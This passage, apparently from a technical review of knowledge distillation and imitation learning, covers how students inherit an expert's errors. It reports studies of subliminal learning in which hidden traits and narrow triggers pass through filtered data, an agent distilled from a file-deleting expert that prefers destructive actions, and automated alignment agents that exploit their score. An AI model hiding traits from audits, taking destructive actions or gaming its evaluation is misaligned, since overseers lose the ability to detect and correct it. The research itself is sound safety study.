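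The problem didn't appear on the easier CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, where distillation improved accuracy even on the worst class. When the researchers removed images from CIFAR-100 to make some classes rare, distillation raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.5. When they did the same to CIFAR-10, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points, so rarity alone doesn't predict a loss.

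A better predictor is whether the expert is confidently wrong. Lukasik and colleagues divided the classes of an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the expert's accuracy. The student was generally less accurate than the expert in the five groups where the expert, on average, gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The pattern also appeared in census data, where distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

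The hard labels here were the true classes, which an imitation learner usually doesn't have. Hard labels from the expert would have contained the same confident errors as its soft labels, so this result doesn't show that an expert's hard labels are better than its soft ones. Lukasik and colleagues' remedy, which reduces the expert's influence on classes it handles badly, also needs some true labels to identify those classes.

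In a later check, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained every model five times and counted the classes whose relative accuracy changed significantly. On ImageNet, they distilled a 50-layer network into an 18-layer one:

| Temperature | Classes that differ from an ordinary student | Classes that differ from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 3 | 113 | 265 |
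| 4 | 169 | 237 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 |

A higher temperature makes the student's strengths and weaknesses more like the expert's and less like those of a student trained on true labels. At the significance threshold used, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would differ by chance. The 77 in the first row is only slightly above that number, while the other counts are well above it. The counts don't distinguish classes that improved from classes that got worse.

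Learning more of the expert's pattern can make a student fairer. In tests on data that included attributes such as sex, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that raising the temperature made the student's predictions more even across groups, sometimes more even than the expert's. The benefit didn't extend to extreme temperatures of 20 and above.

### Faults that the chosen action hides

A soft label can pass on an expert's score that is too high for a bad action, even if the expert never takes that action, as in the earlier grid example. If the student learns to rank that action second, the fault appears only when something rules out the first choice and the student takes the second.

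Soft labels can pass on what the expert has memorised about cases that the student never sees. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained experts on random inputs with random labels, so there was no rule to learn and the experts could only memorise the answers. Students trained on an expert's soft labels for some of the inputs also gave the correct answers for inputs they had not seen, in some cases all of them. The effect depended strongly on the temperature.

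Suppose the expert is a linear two-class model with 100 weights. The log odds in each soft label equal a weighted sum of the input's known features, so each label gives one equation for the weights. With soft labels for 100 linearly independent inputs, a student can solve for all the weights and reproduce the expert's answer on every other input, memorised or not. A chosen-action label gives only the sign of the sum, so many sets of weights remain possible.

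Soft labels don't always leak more than hard labels in language models. Borkar and colleagues found that students reproduced more passages specific to their expert when trained on its generated text (hard labels) than on its probabilities (soft labels). But these students were much smaller than their expert, so they couldn't have recovered its whole function.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

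In subliminal learning, a student picks up an expert's trait from data that has no apparent connection with that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In their basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a language model that it was obsessed with an animal, for example cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The numbers were sampled labels, so the effect doesn't need soft labels.

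Cloud and colleagues explained it by a shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the expert and the student both start from the same parameters, and fine-tuning has moved the expert by a small amount Δ. On any inputs, the expert's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. If the student reduces the squared difference with a gradient step of size η, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ (with a factor of 2 absorbed into η), and

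$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the expert's parameters, whatever the inputs are about. As the student moves towards the expert, it may pick up the trait, though the inequality doesn't guarantee this. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from different parameters.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and sampled labels directly. The researchers first taught an expert to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill it couldn't have encountered before. The expert then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers removed anything that contained digits or words from the task. The soft labels were the expert's 32 most probable tokens at each position, filtered the same way.

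The soft-label student explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the expert and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the task itself. The student trained on sampled tokens explained none of the variance, though it had learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

A second expert answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on soft labels for 90,000 of its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and never on others. A student trained on sampled tokens reached 17.0% at best, and needed a data set 50 times as large. The comparison isn't exact, because the sampled-token student had a different expert.

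The difference fits the earlier result that sampled labels give the same average gradient as soft labels, but with more noise. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one number from 1.0% to 1.1%. A single soft label shows the change exactly, but with sampled labels it takes about 40,000 draws for the change to be twice the standard error. A chosen-action label wouldn't show the change unless the number became the top choice.

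Sampled tokens were enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. An expert trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated questions, and training on them raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model gained nothing from such answers, though it learned the task easily when trained on it directly.

### Does the student need the same starting point?

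*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared starting point helps a student inherit an expert's hidden preference but isn't necessary. The experts were small language models given a preference for an animal, and the test was whether their students named that animal more often. When students trained on number sequences sampled from the expert, 97% of those built on the expert's own base model had a stronger preference than every control student. The share fell to 19% when the two base models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data. Among students that exceeded the controls, the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points if the base model was the same and by less than one point if it was different.

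With on-policy soft labels, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in the main comparison. Soft labels also needed fewer training steps. Filtering a data set's text doesn't filter its soft labels, which partly explains the transfer. The researchers had screened the text for animal words, but the expert still gave those words higher probabilities at each position. Removing animal names from the loss cut the transfer sharply, and almost eliminated it in one test between models of different sizes.

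Keeping only the expert's most probable tokens didn't prevent transfer either, and transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens per position. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it doesn't depend on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices.

### An agent that learns to delete

Hard labels can also pass on a harmful preference. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an expert to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. They discarded every plan that mentioned anything destructive and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

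Some of this increase came from the style of the plans, which were short and committed immediately to one action. Students of a harmless expert that wrote in the same style chose destruction 6.9% of the time. When the agents could investigate before acting, the gap between the two groups was 20 percentage points. The results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% on the original test, so the average is only a rough guide.

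The filter may itself have helped pass on the preference. It removed between 39% and 84% of the expert's plans but almost none of the harmless experts' plans, so the remaining tasks were a biased selection even if each plan looked safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preference also passed between larger models, where the filter removed few plans. An automated auditor that checked the plans one at a time found only one more to remove out of 1,200, and the students' preference didn't weaken.

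Dang and colleagues recommend inspecting the training data and testing how the expert and student behave in ambiguous situations. Such tests can still miss a fault with a narrow trigger. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking student models answered in English on every test prompt without a female name.

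## What can be done when only the expert's chosen actions were recorded?

Records of human behaviour usually contain only states and actions, so engineers cannot tell from them which decisions were mistakes or how the other actions compared. If the expert can still finish a run from any state, engineers can collect action values. Otherwise, they can weight the records by quality, change the labels, ask for more labels, or start with a student that is already capable enough to choose differently from the expert.

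### Rating some of the records

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, suggest having people rate a fraction of the records. They argue that judging is often easier than doing; a basketball fan, for example, can recognise good play without being able to play well.

Each rating is a confidence score r(x), the probability that record x, a state with its action, came from the optimal policy. If a share α of all records did, Bayes' rule gives

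$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}$$

where p is the distribution of the whole log and p_opt that of its good part. Weighting each record by r(x)/α therefore makes the mixed log behave like a sample from the optimal policy.

Suppose a log has 100 records from one grid state. A poor rewiring appears 60 times with a score of 0.1, and a good one appears 40 times with a score of 0.9. Then α is 0.42, the weights are about 0.24 and 2.14, and the good rewiring's share rises from 40% to 86%, whereas a majority vote would have kept the poor one. Ratings can remove a systematic error, but only if the raters recognise it.

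Both of Wu and colleagues' algorithms extend generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the student's behaviour from the expert's, and the student learns by trial and error to make the two harder to tell apart. The student needs to act in the environment but doesn't need a reward. The first algorithm, 2IWIL, predicts scores for the unrated records and then runs GAIL with the records weighted by their scores. The other, IC-GAIL, mixes the student's behaviour with the bad part of the log and trains the student until the mixture matches the whole log, so the student has to supply the good part.

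In tests on simulated robots, a third of the records came from a fully trained policy and the rest from two partly trained ones. Of all the records, 20% had scores. IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL. Ordinary GAIL did much worse on the same records.

The raters were simulated too, by a classifier trained on the demonstrations. Adding random noise to its scores did little harm on the one task where Wu and colleagues tried it, but independent noise is a mild test because human raters could all favor the same bad habit and consistently score it highly.

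### Working out who is skilled

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the ratings with the name of the person who supplied each record. Its method, LEOS-IL, treats every demonstrator's records as a mixture of the same two policies, one good and one poor, in proportions that differ between demonstrators. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of their records that comes from the good policy.

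Take two demonstrators with expertise of 0.9 and 0.1 who supply equally many records. The first supplies 90% of the good records and 10% of the poor ones. If f(x) is the probability that record x is good, then

$$P(\text{first demonstrator}\mid x)=0.1+0.8\,f(x)$$

A classifier trained to predict which demonstrator produced a record can therefore also be used to find f. If it gives a record a 70% chance of coming from the first demonstrator, the record has a 75% chance of being good.

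Since nobody knows the expertise levels, the program starts from random guesses and alternates between two steps. It trains the scoring model using the current guesses, then sets each person's expertise to the share of their records that score above 0.5. It restarts if all the estimates come out nearly equal. The scores can also come out reversed, with the poor policy labelled as good, so an expert checks five records, though checking one worked about as well. The student then learns by trial and error with the scores as its reward, while the program keeps refining the scoring model.

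In the hardest test, six demonstrators had expertise between 0.05 and 0.15, so about 90% of the records were poor. The table gives the average reward.

| Simulated robot | Best rival method | LEOS-IL | GAIL on the good records only | Policy behind the good records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
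| Walker2d | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

The best competing method did about as well as the poor policy that had supplied most of the data, except on Walker2d. LEOS-IL did far better. Only 43% to 79% of the records its first stage labelled good were actually good, but refining the scores during the student's training raised this to between 88% and 99.9%.

The first stage performed poorly because the demonstrators were so similar. When two demonstrators have expertise of 0.15 and 0.05, the better one supplies 75% of the good records but also 47% of the poor ones. An error of five percentage points in guessing which demonstrator produced a record then shifts f by 0.18, compared with 0.06 in the earlier example.

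The method also needs an estimate of what share of the records are good, because during refinement it treats that share of the highest-scoring records as good. Pan and colleagues used the true share, which an engineer wouldn't know. On Ant, where the true share was 10%, setting it to 15% cut the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and setting it to 20% cut the reward to 1,757. Setting it to 5% barely lowered the reward, so it is safer to guess low.

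In the experiment, everyone's bad records came from a single poor policy, an early version of the good one. Real people are unlikely to share one. If two demonstrators make the same mistake equally often, the classifier can't use it to tell them apart. In the example with expertise of 0.9 and 0.1, the mistake scores 0.5. A bad habit that is more common among otherwise skilled people would score as good.

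### Moving the labels

Weighting can discard a bad action but can't supply a better one. Counter-BC, the method of Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, trains the student on actions near the recorded one. It is meant for continuous actions such as steering angles. For each recorded action a in state s, let C(s, a) be all feasible actions within a distance Δ. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)}\ \sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\bar\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

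where π̄ is the student's own distribution, rescaled to sum to 1 over C(s, a). This amounts to a soft label whose probabilities come from the student. The loss is lowest when the student is confident of a single action, and any action within Δ of the recorded one will do.

For example, a driver on a straight road might steer by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 at three neighbouring points. Behaviour cloning with a flexible network would learn the wobble. With Δ = 0.25, steering by 0.3 is acceptable at all three points, and a network that gives similar outputs in similar states will tend to learn a steady course like this one.

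When Δ is zero, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. When Δ is very large, any policy that confidently picks one action per state minimises the loss, whatever the records contain. Sagheb and Losey recommend 0.2 to 0.5 for actions scaled to a unit sphere, with higher values for less skilled people.

In an air-hockey test of Counter-BC, 20 people each steered a robot arm by joystick for two minutes. The robot trained on samples of 200 to 3,200 recorded actions, or 10 to 160 seconds of play. Across 50 training runs per method, the robot hit the puck significantly more often when trained with Counter-BC than with ordinary behaviour cloning or two methods that reweight the records. Counter-BC also improved on behaviour cloning by 21% in a simulated can-moving task, using existing demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill.

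Some of this gain may come from less variable actions rather than better labels. The students sampled their actions from a normal distribution, and Counter-BC's loss favours a narrow one. Having the behaviour-cloning student always take its mean action would test this.

Counter-BC can't correct a constant bias. If the driver always steers 0.2 too far to the left, the biased policy is just as simple as the correct one and matches the recorded actions more closely. The method also needs a meaningful distance between actions, which a numbered list of substation rewirings doesn't provide. When there are several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, it tends to keep only one.

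Label smoothing needs no such distance, but it adds no knowledge either. Spreading a share ε of the label evenly over K feasible actions changes the probabilities that a converged student learns from p(a) to

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p(a)+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Label smoothing keeps the actions in the same order, so a greedy student repeats the same errors. With the grid's list of 2,030 actions, a student that matched labels with 10% smoothing and sampled from them would pick a switching action at random in one decision out of ten. Smoothing can still help by limiting overconfidence when data is scarce.

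### Asking again, or asking someone else

Querying the expert repeatedly in the same state gives an estimate of the expert's real distribution over actions. If an expert would choose the second rewiring 26.9% of the time, the standard error of the estimated share is 14 percentage points with ten answers and 4.4 with 100. Rare choices need more answers, because an action with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100.

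Asking the expert the same question repeatedly can show how often it chooses each action, but only if its answers vary independently. A search program that always takes its top-scoring action will return the same answer every time, and a person may remember the earlier question. Even a perfect estimate of these frequencies doesn't measure how good each action is, so a majority vote can remove occasional slips but not habitual errors.

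Asking several people also dilutes the habits they don't share, but someone then has to decide how much weight each person gets. Accuracy can be a misleading guide. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that are linear in their labels and trained with squared error, which inherit only the errors they can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of experts have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

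Suppose two power grid operators make equally many mistakes, but the first operator's depend on the time of day and the second's depend on line load. The first operator is the better expert for a student that observes line load but not the time of day, because the student averages over the first operator's mistakes but would learn the second's.

Disagreements between experts aren't enough to determine the right weighting, because an error that all the experts share produces no disagreement. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the unlabelled data and the experts' answers are identical but the right weightings are opposite. A few correct labels can show which weighting to use. In their analysis, the number needed depends on how many differences between experts remain unresolved, not on the student's complexity.

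### A student that knows more than its expert

Weak-to-strong training uses knowledge the student already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used it at OpenAI to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small model in the role of the person:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the expert.
2. Have it label new examples.
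3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{expert}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{expert}}$$

where the ceiling is the score from step 4. In an image-recognition version, the expert was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.415.

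The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Only the chess labels were hard.

| Task | Labels | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Soft | Over 20% with very weak experts, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term |
| Best move in chess puzzles | Hard | Near zero with the weakest experts, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
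| Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Soft | About 10% | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

Students almost always beat their experts. In chess, however, some students trained on hard labels from much weaker experts solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

The confidence term mixes the student's own answer into the label. For a yes-or-no question, the training target becomes

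$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{expert}}+\alpha\,\hat y_{\text{student}}$$

where ŷ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is now the weight on that answer. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the expert gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans towards yes, the target is 0.80. With a hard "no" from the expert it is still 0.75. At full weight the student's answer always prevails, so the expert influences the student mainly early on and on questions where the student is undecided.

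With the smallest expert and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the expert's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students, which had less knowledge to rely on. The rounding threshold also assumes that half the answers are yes. Burns and colleagues consider this balancing practical only when there are few classes, so a controller with 2,030 actions would need a different version.

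A smaller experiment shows which errors the student drops without the confidence term. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using hard labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. When the expert used a subset of the student's own inputs, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes, the student was barely more accurate than the expert. When the mistakes were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of mistake, the student removed most of the random ones but kept the reproducible ones, coming close to the accuracy the expert had before the random errors were added.

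### What later work changed

Later theory mostly supports this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that require an accurate, well-calibrated expert and a student that does not train for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen the effect of training too long in their experiments. When the gap between expert and student was large, the student's accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had seen all the data once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes existing theories as giving the student an advantage through greater capacity, different regularisation or early stopping, and examines whether any such advantage is necessary.

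Unfamiliar data is still a problem. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students with weak experts still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and confidently wrong labels can make training unstable when the data changes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies misleading patterns, such as bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved results substantially across ten pairs of models.

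The highest reported recovery comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods on a pair of Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents could test their ideas against a score, which someone with only a log of actions can't do. A technical post by Anthropic describes agents exploiting the score in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The 97% is therefore a result on one benchmark and doesn't establish how well a ready-made method would work elsewhere.

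The table lists what each method needs beyond the recorded actions.

| Method | Extra information needed | Errors it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Ratings for some records; access to the environment | Slips and habits that the raters recognise |
| Expertise estimation | Who supplied each record; differences in skill; at least one expert check; a rough share of good records; access to the environment | Errors more common among weaker demonstrators |
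| Counter-BC | A meaningful distance between actions; a guess at the size of the errors | Small errors that vary between similar states |
| Label smoothing | None | None directly; it limits overconfidence |
| Repeated queries | An expert whose answers vary independently | Slips |
| Several experts | More people; some correct labels to weight them | Slips, and habits that few of them share |
| Weak-to-strong training | A student that already knows much of the task | Errors that the student can't easily reproduce |
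| The same with a confidence term | A student that is usually right when it disagrees | Also some habits that contradict what the student knows |
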